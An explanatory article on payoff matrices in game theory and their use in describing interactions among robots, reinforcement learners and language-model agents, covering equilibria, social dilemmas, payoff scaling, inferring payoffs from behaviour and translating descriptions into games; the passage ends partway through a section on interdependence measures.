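# Payoff matrices as descriptions of interaction among artificial agents

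## What is a payoff matrix, and how did it come to describe artificial agents?

A payoff matrix is a table that gives each agent's payoff for every combination of actions the agents can take. An agent is anything that selects among actions, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a computer program. A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for an agent. Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the best action for one agent depends on what others do. Game theorists call the table a normal-form or strategic-form game, and social psychologists call it an outcome matrix. Both fields developed it to describe people. Roboticists and AI researchers later used it to describe robots that work beside people, programs that learn alongside one another and, most recently, language models that choose actions based on a written description.

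### Building a matrix

Two robots in a warehouse might each have to choose an aisle without knowing where the other is going. One aisle holds heavy crates that only two robots together can lift, and the other holds light parcels that one robot can carry alone. If both go to the crates, each receives a payoff of 4. If only one goes there, it can lift nothing and receives 0, while the other has the parcels to itself and receives 3. If both go to the parcels, they block each other's way and receive 1 each. Two agents with two actions each have four possible combinations of actions, so the table has four cells.

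| | Robot 2: crates | Robot 2: parcels |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1: crates** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Robot 1: parcels** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

By convention, the first number in a cell is the row agent's payoff and the second is the column agent's. The robots can set off at different times, as long as neither knows the other's choice when it makes its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of two businesses planning marketing campaigns. One may commit months before the other, but they are still playing a simultaneous game if neither knows what the other has decided.

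Formally, a payoff matrix consists of a finite set of agents N = {1, …, n}; a non-empty set of actions Aᵢ for each agent i; and a payoff function uᵢ : A₁ × … × Aₙ → ℝ for each agent i, which assigns a real number to every combination of one action per agent. In the warehouse, n is 2, both action sets are {crates, parcels}, and u₁(parcels, crates) = 3. Unlike in an ordinary decision problem, each agent's payoff depends on the other agents' actions as well as its own. Going to the parcels is worth 3 to Robot 1 if Robot 2 goes to the crates, and 1 if Robot 2 also goes to the parcels.

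Agents may also randomise. A strategy is then a list of probabilities, one for each action, and its payoff is the average of the cells, weighted by each cell's probability. If both robots choose by tossing a fair coin, each robot's average payoff is (4 + 0 + 3 + 1) / 4 = 2.

The numbers in this example are stipulations, and nothing so far depends on what they measure or who supplied them.

### Dominance, best response and equilibrium

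Researchers often use three matrices, each with two agents and two actions. The payoffs below are from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), a study of learning agents by the AI company DeepMind. C means "cooperate" and D means "defect". Each column heading lists the first agent's action and then the second's, and the payoffs are in the same order.

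| Game | C, C | C, D | D, C | D, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Chicken | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma takes its name from a story about two robbers under arrest. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a prisoner who confesses while the other refuses goes free, and the other gets ten years. If both confess, each gets five years. If both refuse, each gets two, for stealing the getaway car. To refuse is to cooperate with the other prisoner and to confess is to defect. Now compare one prisoner's payoffs. If the other cooperates, defecting brings 4 and cooperating 3. If the other defects, defecting brings 1 and cooperating 0. Defection is better either way, and game theorists say that one action strictly dominates another when it pays more whatever the other agents do.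 Strike out the dominated action for both prisoners and only one cell remains, the one in which both confess. (The encyclopedia writes 2 where Leibo and colleagues write 1 for that cell. The argument needs only the order of the payoffs, which is the same.)

A best response is an action that gives an agent its highest payoff, given what the others do. A strictly dominant action is the only best response whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which every agent is playing a best response to the others, so no agent would gain by changing its strategy alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

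Mutual defection also leaves room for a Pareto improvement, which is a move to another outcome that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. Moving to mutual cooperation would raise both payoffs from 1 to 3. Agents who choose separately cannot sustain mutual cooperation, because each would gain by defecting from it. A promise beforehand does not change the payoffs, so each prisoner still does better by breaking it. Letting one prisoner decide first while the other watches does not help either. A second prisoner who has seen the first refuse still gets 4 by confessing and only 3 by refusing. The first can foresee this, so both confess.

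The Prisoner's Dilemma is the most famous payoff matrix, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against treating it as typical. A mechanical procedure can solve it because every row and column is either dominant or dominated, which is not true of most matrices.

The warehouse is a Stag Hunt, with crates as C and parcels as D. (In the original story, hunters can bring down a stag together or catch a hare alone.) Neither action dominates, because the best response to cooperation is to cooperate (4 rather than 3) and the best response to defection is to defect (1 rather than 0). Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both Nash equilibria, and moving from the second to the first is a Pareto improvement. If p is the probability that the other agent cooperates, cooperation yields 4p on average and defection yields 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Cooperation is better if p is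 above one half, and defection is better if p is below. A robot with good reason to doubt that the other will go to the crates should therefore go to the parcels, even though both would be better off if both went to the crates.

In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves (C) loses face. The best response to cooperation is to defect (4 against 3), and the best response to defection is to cooperate (1 against 0). The equilibria without randomisation are the two cells in which one agent receives 4 and the other 1. Cooperation now yields 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1 and defection 4p, so the threshold is again one half, but now defection is better if the other agent will probably cooperate. Pareto improvement cannot decide between the two equilibria, because moving from one to the other lowers one agent's payoff by 3.

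Stag Hunt and Chicken each have one more equilibrium, in which each agent cooperates with probability one half and receives 2 on average. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many agents and actions has at least one equilibrium if the agents may randomise, but not that it has only one. An agent can ignore p in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Stag Hunt and Chicken its choice depends on p, which the matrix does not include.

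### Social dilemmas and other mixtures of motive

All three games are symmetric: swap the agents and the payoffs stay the same. Four numbers are then enough to describe them. R (for "reward") is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P ("punishment") for mutual defection, S ("sucker") for cooperating alone and T ("temptation") for defecting alone. Leibo and colleagues, who take the formulation from earlier work, count such a game as a social dilemma if it meets four conditions:

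1. R > P: mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation is better than cooperating with a defector.
3. 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation is better than an even chance of exploiting and being exploited.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both.

The third condition is the least obvious. Suppose R were 3, S were 0 and T were 7. Two agents who met repeatedly could take turns exploiting each other and average 3.5 each per round, more than the 3 they would get from steady cooperation. It would then no longer be clear that C should be called cooperation.

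In the fourth condition, T > R is called greed and P > S is called fear. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, since 4 exceeds 3 and 1 exceeds 0. Stag Hunt has only fear, because its T of 3 is less than its R of 4, so an agent does better by cooperating with a partner who is sure to cooperate. Chicken has only greed, because its P of 0 is less than its S of 1. Both words are shorthand for inequalities between payoffs, so they can describe games played by programs that have nothing resembling emotions.

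Social psychologists use the term "social dilemma" a little differently. Van Lange describes social dilemmas broadly as conflicts between immediate self-interest and longer-term collective interests. Both definitions involve a conflict between individual and collective benefit, but the four inequalities do not distinguish immediate from longer-term interests, because a single matrix does not represent the passage of time.

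Social dilemmas belong to a larger class of interactions. In *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) sort interactions by how the agents' rewards are related, a scheme they credit to the economist Thomas Schelling's work of 1960. In a common-interest game, all agents receive the same payoff in every cell, but such a game can still have a poor equilibrium. In Hi-lo, for example, two agents receive 10 each if both pick the first option, 1 each if both pick the second, and nothing if they differ. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, even though it seems absurd that two sensible agents would settle on 1 each.

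In a zero-sum game one agent can gain only what the other loses. The payoffs in each cell add up to zero, or to some other constant, which makes no strategic difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a fugitive who must cross a river by one of three bridges while an armed hunter waits at one of them. The first bridge is safe, falling rocks kill one in ten people who cross the second, and cobras kill one in five on the third. If the fugitive can reason his way to a particular bridge, the hunter can follow the same reasoning and wait there, so no equilibrium exists in which both choose with certainty. If they can randomise, there is exactly one equilibrium. In it, the fugitive must make the hunter equally well off at every bridge, which requires that the probability of the safe bridge equal 0.9 times that of the rocky one and 0.8 times that of the cobra bridge.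 He therefore takes the safe, rocky and cobra bridges about 30, 33 and 37 per cent of the time, choosing the most dangerous one most often. The hunter waits at the safe bridge about 40 per cent of the time, more than at either of the others, and the fugitive survives about 60 per cent of the time.

All other games are mixed-motive games, in which the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Every social dilemma is a mixed-motive game, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken. Some mixed-motive games are not social dilemmas, such as when two friends want to spend the evening together but prefer different restaurants, and neither has a reason to defect.

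### Reinforcement learners

Much of the research on artificial agents in such games concerns reinforcement learners, which are programs that learn by trial and error. At each time step, a reinforcement learner observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then changes, and the program receives a numerical reward. The program chooses actions based on what it observes by following a policy, which Du and colleagues define as a mapping from each state to a probability distribution over actions. It learns by adjusting this policy to increase the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less according to a discount factor between 0 and 1. Leibo and colleagues set this factor at 0.99 per step, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

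This vocabulary fits the matrix closely. When the environment has only one state and the interaction lasts one step, the reward is the payoff and the policy is the strategy. When the agents' joint actions move the environment among many states, the model is a Markov game. A matrix game is the special case with a single state.

The prisoners in the textbook story can study the whole table before they choose, but a reinforcement learner normally has no table, only the rewards that followed its own past actions. If several agents learn at once, each also faces an environment that keeps shifting, because the other agents are part of it and their policies are changing.

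### From economics and psychology to AI

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave game theory its first general mathematical formulation in 1944. Their book, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, traces the basic problems of economics to attempts to state precisely how a person strives for "a maximum of utility". Von Neumann had already proved in 1928 that two-agent zero-sum games have a definite solution, in which each agent gets the highest payoff it can guarantee whatever the other does. Nash's equilibrium extended the analysis to games that are not zero-sum. *The canonical extensive form of a game form Part II. Representation* (2000), a mathematical paper on how matrices relate to game trees, gives "von Neumann-Morgenstern form" as a synonym for normal form, the matrix representation of a game.

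Economists also broadened the idea of an agent in a way that later suited AI. Starting in 1938, Paul Samuelson redefined utility as whatever an agent's choices consistently tend to bring about, without reference to what goes on in its mind. Many theorists keep this definition because they want game theory to cover bears, bees, firms and countries as well as people, and it covers computer programs too.

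In 1953 Lloyd Shapley described games with a changing state, and in 1994 the computer scientist Michael Littman proposed them as a framework for reinforcement learning with more than one agent. Littman dealt with two agents in direct competition. Others extended the framework to general payoffs, with the Nash equilibrium as the solution for an algorithm to find. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2020), a survey organised around these foundations, lists game theory first among the field's sources, ahead of machine learning, stochastic control, psychology and optimisation. Normal-form games are still the opening topic for newcomers in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Intermediate Game Theory*, part of a curriculum for people who want to study cooperation among AI systems.

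The social psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley used the matrix for a different purpose in *The Social Psychology of Groups* (1959), to explain how people in a relationship affect one another. They drew on game theory and on the view of social life as an exchange of rewards and costs. Each number in their matrix, which they called an outcome, is a person's rewards from an encounter minus the costs. The textbook *A First Look* describes the two-by-two matrix as the central analytical device of their theory and introduces it with two murder suspects who must each decide whether to confess, a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with heavier sentences. Kelley and Thibaut fully formalized the theory in *Interpersonal Relations: A Theory of Interdependence* (1978), and it has been known as interdependence theory since.

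The two traditions use the payoff matrix differently. Suppose two people face a Prisoner's Dilemma in money and both cooperate. A game theorist who follows Samuelson will conclude that the sums of money were not their real payoffs, and will look for a matrix in which cooperating was a best response. That matrix already includes everything that motivates the agents, so the remaining work is to find the equilibrium. An interdependence theorist keeps the original matrix as a description of the situation and asks how the two people interpreted it, since people may weigh a partner's outcomes, or the future of the relationship, along with their own outcomes. Much of the work is then to explain how people get from the given payoffs to the ones they act on.

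In the late 2000s, roboticists took up the psychologists' version, the outcome matrix, for robots meant to work with people. A robot that assists a firefighter has to represent who its partner is, what each of them can do in that place, and how much each would gain from every combination of actions. An outcome matrix includes all of this. It also leaves open how the robot should choose, so designers can have it pick the action that is best for itself, best for its partner, or largest in total gain for both, and none of these rules involves computing an equilibrium.

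Reinforcement learning researchers have since asked a question close to the psychologists'. Leibo and colleagues observe that in most earlier work on Markov games, researchers asked what each agent should do. They instead ask "what social effects emerge when each agent uses a particular learning rule?" They still use the game theorists' payoffs and inequalities, but to describe behaviour that nobody prescribed.

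## Where do the numbers in the matrix come from, and what do they mean?

In the warehouse matrix, a robot that has the parcels to itself receives 3. That number could be a material result, such as three parcels or three dollars. It could be a utility, which measures how much the robot's owner prefers this outcome to the others. It could be a reward that a programmer wrote into a learning algorithm. If a language model controls the robot, it could be just a "3" typed into a prompt. The table looks the same in all four cases, but arithmetic that makes sense for money may not make sense for utilities, and an agent may ignore a number in a prompt.

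### Money, utility, reward and text

A matrix of monetary payoffs shows how much each agent would receive, but it doesn't determine what each will choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives an example from Daniel Bernoulli, who argued in 1738 that money is worth less to people the more of it they have. In the example, a lottery ticket offers an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. A rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it and a pauper cannot, although the possible prize is the same for both.

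Most decision theorists now treat utility as a measure of preference and use gambles to put numbers on it. Suppose the robot's owner most prefers lifting the crates together, which we assign a utility of 4, and least prefers lifting nothing, which we assign 0. If the owner is indifferent between having the parcels for certain and a gamble with a three-quarters chance of the crates and a one-quarter chance of nothing, then the parcels have a utility of 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3. According to a representation theorem set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, if an agent's preferences over gambles satisfy certain axioms, some utility function exists such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. These utilities, called von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, can reflect unselfish preferences, such as preferring to give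 money to charity rather than spend it on dinners. A matrix of utilities can therefore describe a different game from a matrix of money payoffs for the same situation.

A programmed reward is a number that the designer's code computes, whatever anyone prefers. Whoever writes the code for several agents also creates a game among them, sometimes without ever drawing a table. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) contains a clear case. Agents stand in a ring, and each either works on its own local question or makes a query that can reveal a hazard in the next agent's case. In a simplified version of the task, agent i's payoff is

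Uᵢ = w_L(1 − eᵢ) − k·eᵢ + w_F·e₍ᵢ₋₁₎ + n·αᵢ·w_T·(e₁ × … × eₙ)

where e is 1 for an agent that queries and 0 for one that works locally. The local question is worth w_L and a query costs k. An agent earns w_F for a correct final choice, which it makes only if the agent before it queried. If all n agents query, the team succeeds, and agent i receives a share αᵢ of the team bonus. With two agents, equal shares and the illustrative weights w_L = 1, k = 1 and w_F = 3, the formula gives each agent these payoffs:

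| Weight on team success | Both query | Only this agent queries | Only the other queries | Neither queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w_T = 1 | 3 | −1 | 4 | 1 |
| w_T = 3 | 5 | −1 | 4 | 1 |

The top row is a Prisoner's Dilemma and the bottom row is a Stag Hunt, so changing one weight in the code changes the kind of game. The shares matter too, even though they don't change the average payoff in any cell. If the whole bonus goes to agent 2, agent 1 again does better by working locally.

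The case for calling a number a payoff is weakest when the number is in a prompt, because nobody pays it and it does not by itself change the model. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026), four language-model agents play roles such as "Industrialist", and in one condition each sees a list of its own payoffs for all 16 combinations of actions. One version of the prompt adds the instruction "Primary objective: maximize your numerical payoff from the matrix." If the numbers were utilities, this instruction would be unnecessary, because utilities by definition describe what the agent prefers. We can tell whether the numbers in a prompt describe a language model's preferences only by observing its choices.

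### What rescaling leaves unchanged

Utilities carry more information than a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Suppose carrying the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry without it 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 and leaving it yields 4 on average, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but taking the umbrella yields 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home. In the warehouse example, raising the payoff for lifting the crates together from 4 to 10 also preserves the order of the outcomes, but a robot should then go to the crates if the probability that the other does so is above one eighth, rather than one half.

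The zero point and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in their zero and in the size of a degree, and neither is more correct. Similarly, multiplying all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, never changes which gamble has the higher average utility. So an outcome with utility 4 is not "twice as good" as one with utility 2, since adding 10 to both would change the ratio to 14 to 12.

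In a game, each agent's payoffs can have their own unit, and even more freedom is available. Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, studies transformations of the form

u′ᵢ(a) = αᵢ·uᵢ(a) + cᵢ(a₋ᵢ), with αᵢ > 0,

where a is a combination of actions and a₋ᵢ is the part of it that the other agents choose. The added constant may differ for each combination of the others' actions. If the payoffs are in dollars, for example, we may multiply the first agent's by 5, or add 10 dollars to them wherever the second agent plays its third action. An agent choosing a best response compares its own actions while the others' actions stay fixed, so each of the payoffs it compares goes up by the same amount. Best responses and Nash equilibria therefore stay the same. Tewolde proves a converse as well: among transformations that act on each payoff separately,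 no others preserve the Nash equilibria of every game.

This freedom can erase a social dilemma. Suppose two agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, and we subtract 3 from each agent's payoff wherever the other cooperates. Each agent then receives 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, whatever the other does. The best responses are unchanged, but mutual defection is now the best outcome for both agents. Best responses and equilibria depend on how an agent ranks its own actions, whereas a dilemma also depends on how much each agent gains or loses from the other's choice.

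Invariance is also a useful test for language models. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) multiplies every payoff in a prompt by the same constant, so any change in behaviour must come from something other than the incentives.

### Adding payoffs across agents

Now multiply only the column agent's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma by ten, as if we had switched that agent from dollars to dimes.

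| | Column: C | Column: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: C** | 3, 30 | 0, 40 |
| **Row: D** | 4, 0 | 1, 10 |

Defection still dominates for both agents, and mutual defection is still the only Nash equilibrium. Mutual cooperation used to have the largest total payoff, 6. Its total is now 33, but the cell where only the column agent defects has a total of 40. Nothing about either agent has changed, yet anyone who defines the best outcome for the group as the one with the largest total would have recommended mutual cooperation before and would now recommend that the column agent exploit the row agent.

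A "total welfare" figure therefore needs a unit that means the same thing for every agent. Money can serve as that unit, though a dollar may matter more to one agent than to another. Utilities that measure individual preference have no common unit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we cannot assume that Alice's 10 equals Bob's 10, any more than that an A in differential equations equals an A in basket weaving. A robot that picks the action with the largest total gain for itself and its human partner has the same problem. If its designer scores the human's outcomes from 0 to 100 and the robot's from 0 to 10, the robot will behave much as if it served the human alone.

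Some comparisons do not need a common unit. The condition 2R > T + S, from the definition of a social dilemma, uses one agent's payoffs at a time. It still holds for both agents in the rescaled table, since 6 exceeds 4 and 60 exceeds 40. Another method, which goes back to Nash, ranks outcomes for a group by subtracting each agent's lowest payoff from its payoff in the cell and multiplying the results. Mutual cooperation scores highest in both tables, with 3 × 3 = 9 in the original and 3 × 30 = 90 in the rescaled one.

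The choice of scale can affect results about AI systems. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, each built around a two-by-two game. Another language model, GPT-5.1, wrote the scenarios and their payoffs. The main measure is how often the tested models reach the outcome with the largest sum of payoffs. Mutual cooperation has the largest sum in all 490 Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, by a comfortable margin, but in only 61 per cent of the Chicken scenarios. In the other Chicken scenarios, a lopsided outcome either ties with mutual cooperation (33 per cent) or has a larger sum (6 per cent).

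To test how much this matters, Cobben and colleagues redrew the payoffs of every scenario 1,000 times while preserving their order. The best outcome changed in 67 per cent of the redraws in Chicken, and the models' overall scores fell by 8 points on average, although their ranking barely moved. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the best outcome could not change, because the redraws kept 2R above T + S. Each redraw also applied the same change to both agents, so none of them tested the kind of change in the table above. Cobben and colleagues justify adding the two agents' payoffs by arguing that the games look the same from both sides, so the agents share a scale. This is reasonable for invented scenarios, but it would be harder to defend for two real firms or governments, whose payoffs nobody has made symmetric.

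### Matrices that designers and robots fill

The simplest way to fill a matrix is to stipulate the payoffs. A designer who also writes the environment's rewards cannot get them wrong, because the agents receive whatever the code computes. A designer who has a simulator but no table can estimate each cell by running policies against one another and averaging the results. Outside such environments, a stipulated matrix is a conjecture, and designers may choose different numbers. *Game-to-Real Gap* (2026) analyses agents that each plan with their own model of the game. Even if every agent plays an equilibrium strategy from its own model, their combined actions need not form an equilibrium in any of these models, and the agents can do worse than each predicted. For example, a robot that relies on the warehouse matrix may go to the crates expecting 4. If the other robot's matrix contains a much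 higher payoff for the parcels, that robot will go to the parcels, and the first robot will get 0.

A robot that works with people cannot rely on a table fixed in advance, because it meets different partners in different places. Wagner (2009), in *Creating and Using Matrix Representations of Social Interaction*, proposed two algorithms with which a robot can build the matrix itself. The robot keeps a self model, which consists of a list of its own actions and a utility function. It also keeps partner models, each with a list of observable features (such as height, hair colour and tools), a list of the partner's actions and the partner's utility function. The matrix-creation algorithm starts with an empty table, identifies the partner from its features, labels the columns with the robot's actions and the rows with the partner's, and fills each cell by looking up the two utility functions.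 The resulting matrix is only as accurate as the models behind it. A second algorithm, called interact-and-update, improves them:

1. The robot uses features of the surroundings to select a self model, and features of the partner to find the closest match in its database of partner models. At the start the database holds only a copy of the robot's own model, so the robot assumes that a stranger has the same actions and preferences as itself.
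2. It creates the matrix, chooses the action with the best outcome for itself, and predicts that the partner will do likewise.
3. It acts, and then observes what the partner did and what outcome each of them received.
4. If the partner did something unexpected, the robot adds the action to the partner model if it is new, and records its outcome. If the partner acted as predicted but received a different outcome, the robot corrects the number for that pair of actions. It corrects its self model in the same way.
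5. It deletes actions that the partner has rarely used.

When the partner takes a new action in step 4, the robot observes the outcome for only one of the cells that involve that action. It enters this outcome in all of them, as if its own choice made no difference. Wagner calls this the action independence assumption and describes the recorded values as placeholders for what the robot does not yet know.

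Wagner tested the algorithms in a simulator, with a person who followed a script and reported each outcome when the robot asked. In one experiment, the robot met a doctor in five environments, including a museum, a prison and a disaster site. In the other, it met a police officer, a firefighter, a doctor and a citizen at the disaster site. Each test ran for 20 interactions. The accuracy score averaged the share of entries in the robot's model that were true and the share of true entries that the model contained. When each agent's outcome depended only on its own action, the partner models eventually became fully accurate. Their accuracy rose sharply after the eleventh interaction, when the robot began to discard rarely used actions. When outcomes depended on both agents' actions, the accuracy of the utilities reached only 64 per cent in the first experiment and 63 per cent in the second.

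The action independence assumption explains the gap. Suppose a firefighter gains 8 from containing a fire if the robot helps and 0 if it does not. A robot that first sees this action while it is helping will enter 8 in both cells. The cell in which it stays away will be wrong at least until the robot stays away while the firefighter contains the fire. *Outcome Matrix based Phrase Selection* (Wagner, 2011) gives an example of the kind of effect this assumption ignores, a matrix in which one individual's choice raises or lowers the other's outcome by 6 units. The algorithm was least accurate when an agent's outcome depended on the other's action. Those are the cases where a matrix is most useful, because an agent whose outcome depends only on its own action needs just one number per action.

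The scoring was also lenient, counting a utility as correct if it was within 1 of the true value. In Wagner's example of a police officer's preferences, limiting access is worth 1, directing traffic 0 and searching for victims −1, so an error as large as the gap between the officer's first and second choices would have counted as correct. The partners had fixed preferences and there was no noise. Wagner acknowledges that the algorithm will have difficulty with partners who randomise, and that perceiving another person's outcome is hard. A therapy robot, for example, might have to ask whether an exercise hurts.

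A physical robot handled one simple case in which the outcome depended on both partners' choices. It could look at either a victim or a hazard, and victims survived only if the robot and a person playing a firefighter worked on the same task. The robot first assumed that the firefighter shared its preference and went to the victim. After one correction, it went to the hazard, as the firefighter preferred. Wagner's dissertation, *The role of trust and relationships in human-robot social interaction* (2009), builds on these matrices to let a robot reason about whether a partner is trustworthy.

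### Inferring payoffs from behaviour

Wagner's robot could ask its partner about outcomes, but often an observer sees only what agents do and must infer payoffs that would explain their behavior. Economists have long done this to estimate how much bidders value the goods in an auction. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) traces the approach from economics to computer science, where it is called inverse game theory.

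The main obstacle is that many matrices fit the same behaviour. Suppose two agents in a symmetric game defect every time, and an observer knows that this is a Nash equilibrium. The observer can conclude only that P is at least as large as S, which is true in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt. The observer learns nothing about R or T, because neither agent ever cooperated. A matrix of zeros also fits, and as Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, it fits any equilibrium.

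More data would not entirely remove the ambiguity. Even an observer who knew each agent's best response to every action by the other could not distinguish the Prisoner's Dilemma from the version above in which neither agent affects the other. An agent's choices show how it ranks its own actions, but not how much it would like the other agent to act differently, and the observer would need to know this to tell whether the agents are in a dilemma.

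Barbara and colleagues estimate the whole set of matrices that fit the observed play and leave the choice among them for later. Even estimating the set can be impossible. In their example, the players minimise losses, and the column player always plays its first action. If the row player always plays its second action, its loss from that action must be no greater than its loss from the first. If it very occasionally plays the first action, the two losses must be equal, since a player in equilibrium randomises only between equally good actions. No finite number of observations can reliably distinguish "never" from "almost never", but the two sets of matrices are far apart. The problem becomes solvable if every action in use has at least some known minimum probability. The number of observations required then grows at least in proportion to the number of actions and to the inverse square of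 the error allowed. The problem is also solvable if the players need only be close to equilibrium, though the number of observations required rises steeply as the permitted deviation shrinks.

Observations constrain the payoffs more tightly in some cases than in others, and *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (2016) proposes measuring this by the greatest distance between any two games that fit. Researchers shrink the set of games that fit by adding assumptions or finding better data. *Discerning Solution Concepts* (2019) uses facts that directly affect only one player's payoff, such as a shop's rent, which may alter that shop's decisions without directly affecting its rival's profits. If such facts vary widely enough, they determine the payoffs within the model. Other researchers assume that agents make mistakes but choose better actions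 more often. Under a common version of this assumption, the logarithm of the odds between two actions is proportional to the difference in their average payoffs. If an agent picks one action 73 per cent of the time and the other 27 per cent, the payoffs differ by about one unit, with the size of the unit set by the assumption. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) works with play of this kind and shows that the method fails if the agents explore too few of their options, because the parameters that fit then form an infinite, unbounded set.

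Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning extends the idea to reward functions in changing environments. Researchers usually want to train new agents on the inferred rewards, which is risky because rewards that explain old behaviour well are not necessarily safe to train on. Barbara and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Freihaut and Ramponi that, without further restrictions, equilibria of the inferred game can perform arbitrarily badly in the real one.

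### Translating descriptions into games

Language models can also turn a description in ordinary words into a matrix. *Autoformalization of Game Descriptions using Large Language Models* (2024), an early attempt with OpenAI's GPT-4o, found that the model could mostly infer a suitable matrix even when a story contained no numbers. A larger test by the same group, *Generative Agents for Multi-Agent Autoformalization of Interaction Scenarios* (Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi, 2024), used 110 descriptions of five two-by-two games, half with numerical payoffs and half without. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated each description into a logic program, and a solver checked the syntax and returned any errors for correction.

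When the text included numbers, 86 per cent of each model's programs produced the right matrix. Most of the others lacked a necessary rule and failed when run. Without numbers, the figures fell to 67 per cent for Claude and 68 per cent for GPT-4o, even though the test was easier, requiring only that the payoffs be in the right order for the intended game. Many programs in this test ran properly but represented the wrong game. The worst results, 34 and 30 per cent, were for Matching Pennies, in which one agent wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Mensfelt and colleagues suggest that some descriptions stated who won without stating that the other player lost, though a human reader would probably infer that.

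Deng, Wang and Savani (2025), in *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations*, had language models write code for a game tree, a more general format that shows the order of moves and what each player knows when it moves. A model first works out which situations a player cannot tell apart, then writes the full tree, and receives error messages if the code fails. This method correctly translated all 112 descriptions in an earlier collection by Mensfelt's group, nearly all of them two-by-two games, with 102 correct at the first attempt and 10 at the second. On 18 more varied games, including a simple form of poker, GPT-4o succeeded at least once in five attempts on all 18, and in all five attempts on 11. The difference between succeeding once and succeeding every time matters because the researchers checked the results by hand, and a user without the right answer would not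 know which of the five attempts to keep.

By 2026 a stronger model could almost always produce matrices with the intended structure. Of the 1,535 scenarios in the benchmark by Cobben and colleagues, 1,530 have payoffs in the right order for their game, although GPT-5.1 had already filtered out 281 weaker candidates. However, the instructions for generating the scenarios named the target game. When GPT-5.1 first had to decide which of six games could represent each of 604 real risks from AI, it selected three per risk on average, partly because its instructions told it to be generous. A short description of a risk also seldom makes clear which game fits. An arms race, for example, can be a Prisoner's Dilemma if each side would rather build weapons alone than see both sides disarm, and a Stag Hunt if it would not.

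Some systems leave all of these decisions to a language model. *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) describes a pipeline in which a model reads a user's account of a situation, identifies two players and a unit of payoff, proposes up to ten strategies for each player, and assigns a payoff to every combination. Ordinary code then computes the Nash equilibria. With ten strategies each, the model assigns 200 payoffs, none of them measured. The equilibria follow exactly from those numbers, but the user's account will rarely contain enough information to determine more than the order of the payoffs. Any equilibrium in which the players randomise also depends on the size of the differences between them.

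## What kinds of interdependence can a matrix tell apart?

A two-by-two matrix contains eight payoffs, and it is hard to see from them how much two agents depend on each other or how far their interests agree. Psychologists, game theorists and mathematicians have each devised ways to summarise the payoffs. Most summaries discard some information, so two games can look identical under one scheme and very different under another.

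### Own, partner and joint control

In interdependence theory, Kelley and Thibaut split each agent's payoffs into a part that depends on its own action (BC), a part that depends on its partner's action (PC) and a part that depends on the combination (JC). For an agent with payoffs R, S, T and P, the parts are:

- BC = ½[(R + S) − (T + P)]
- PC = ½[(R + T) − (S + P)]
- JC = ½[(R + P) − (S + T)]

BC is the agent's average gain from cooperating rather than defecting, if its partner is equally likely to do either. PC is its average gain when the partner cooperates rather than defects. JC is its average gain when the two actions match rather than differ. In an asymmetric game, each agent has its own three values.

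The split loses no information, because an agent's payoff in any cell is its average payoff plus or minus half of each part. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the average is 2, and an agent that defects against a cooperator receives 2 + ½(1 + 3 − 0) = 4. The next part of the section explains the indices in the last two columns of this table.

| Game | BC | PC | JC | Interdependence | Correspondence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
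| Prisoner's Dilemma | −1 | 3 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| Stag Hunt | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Chicken | 0 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 0.1 |

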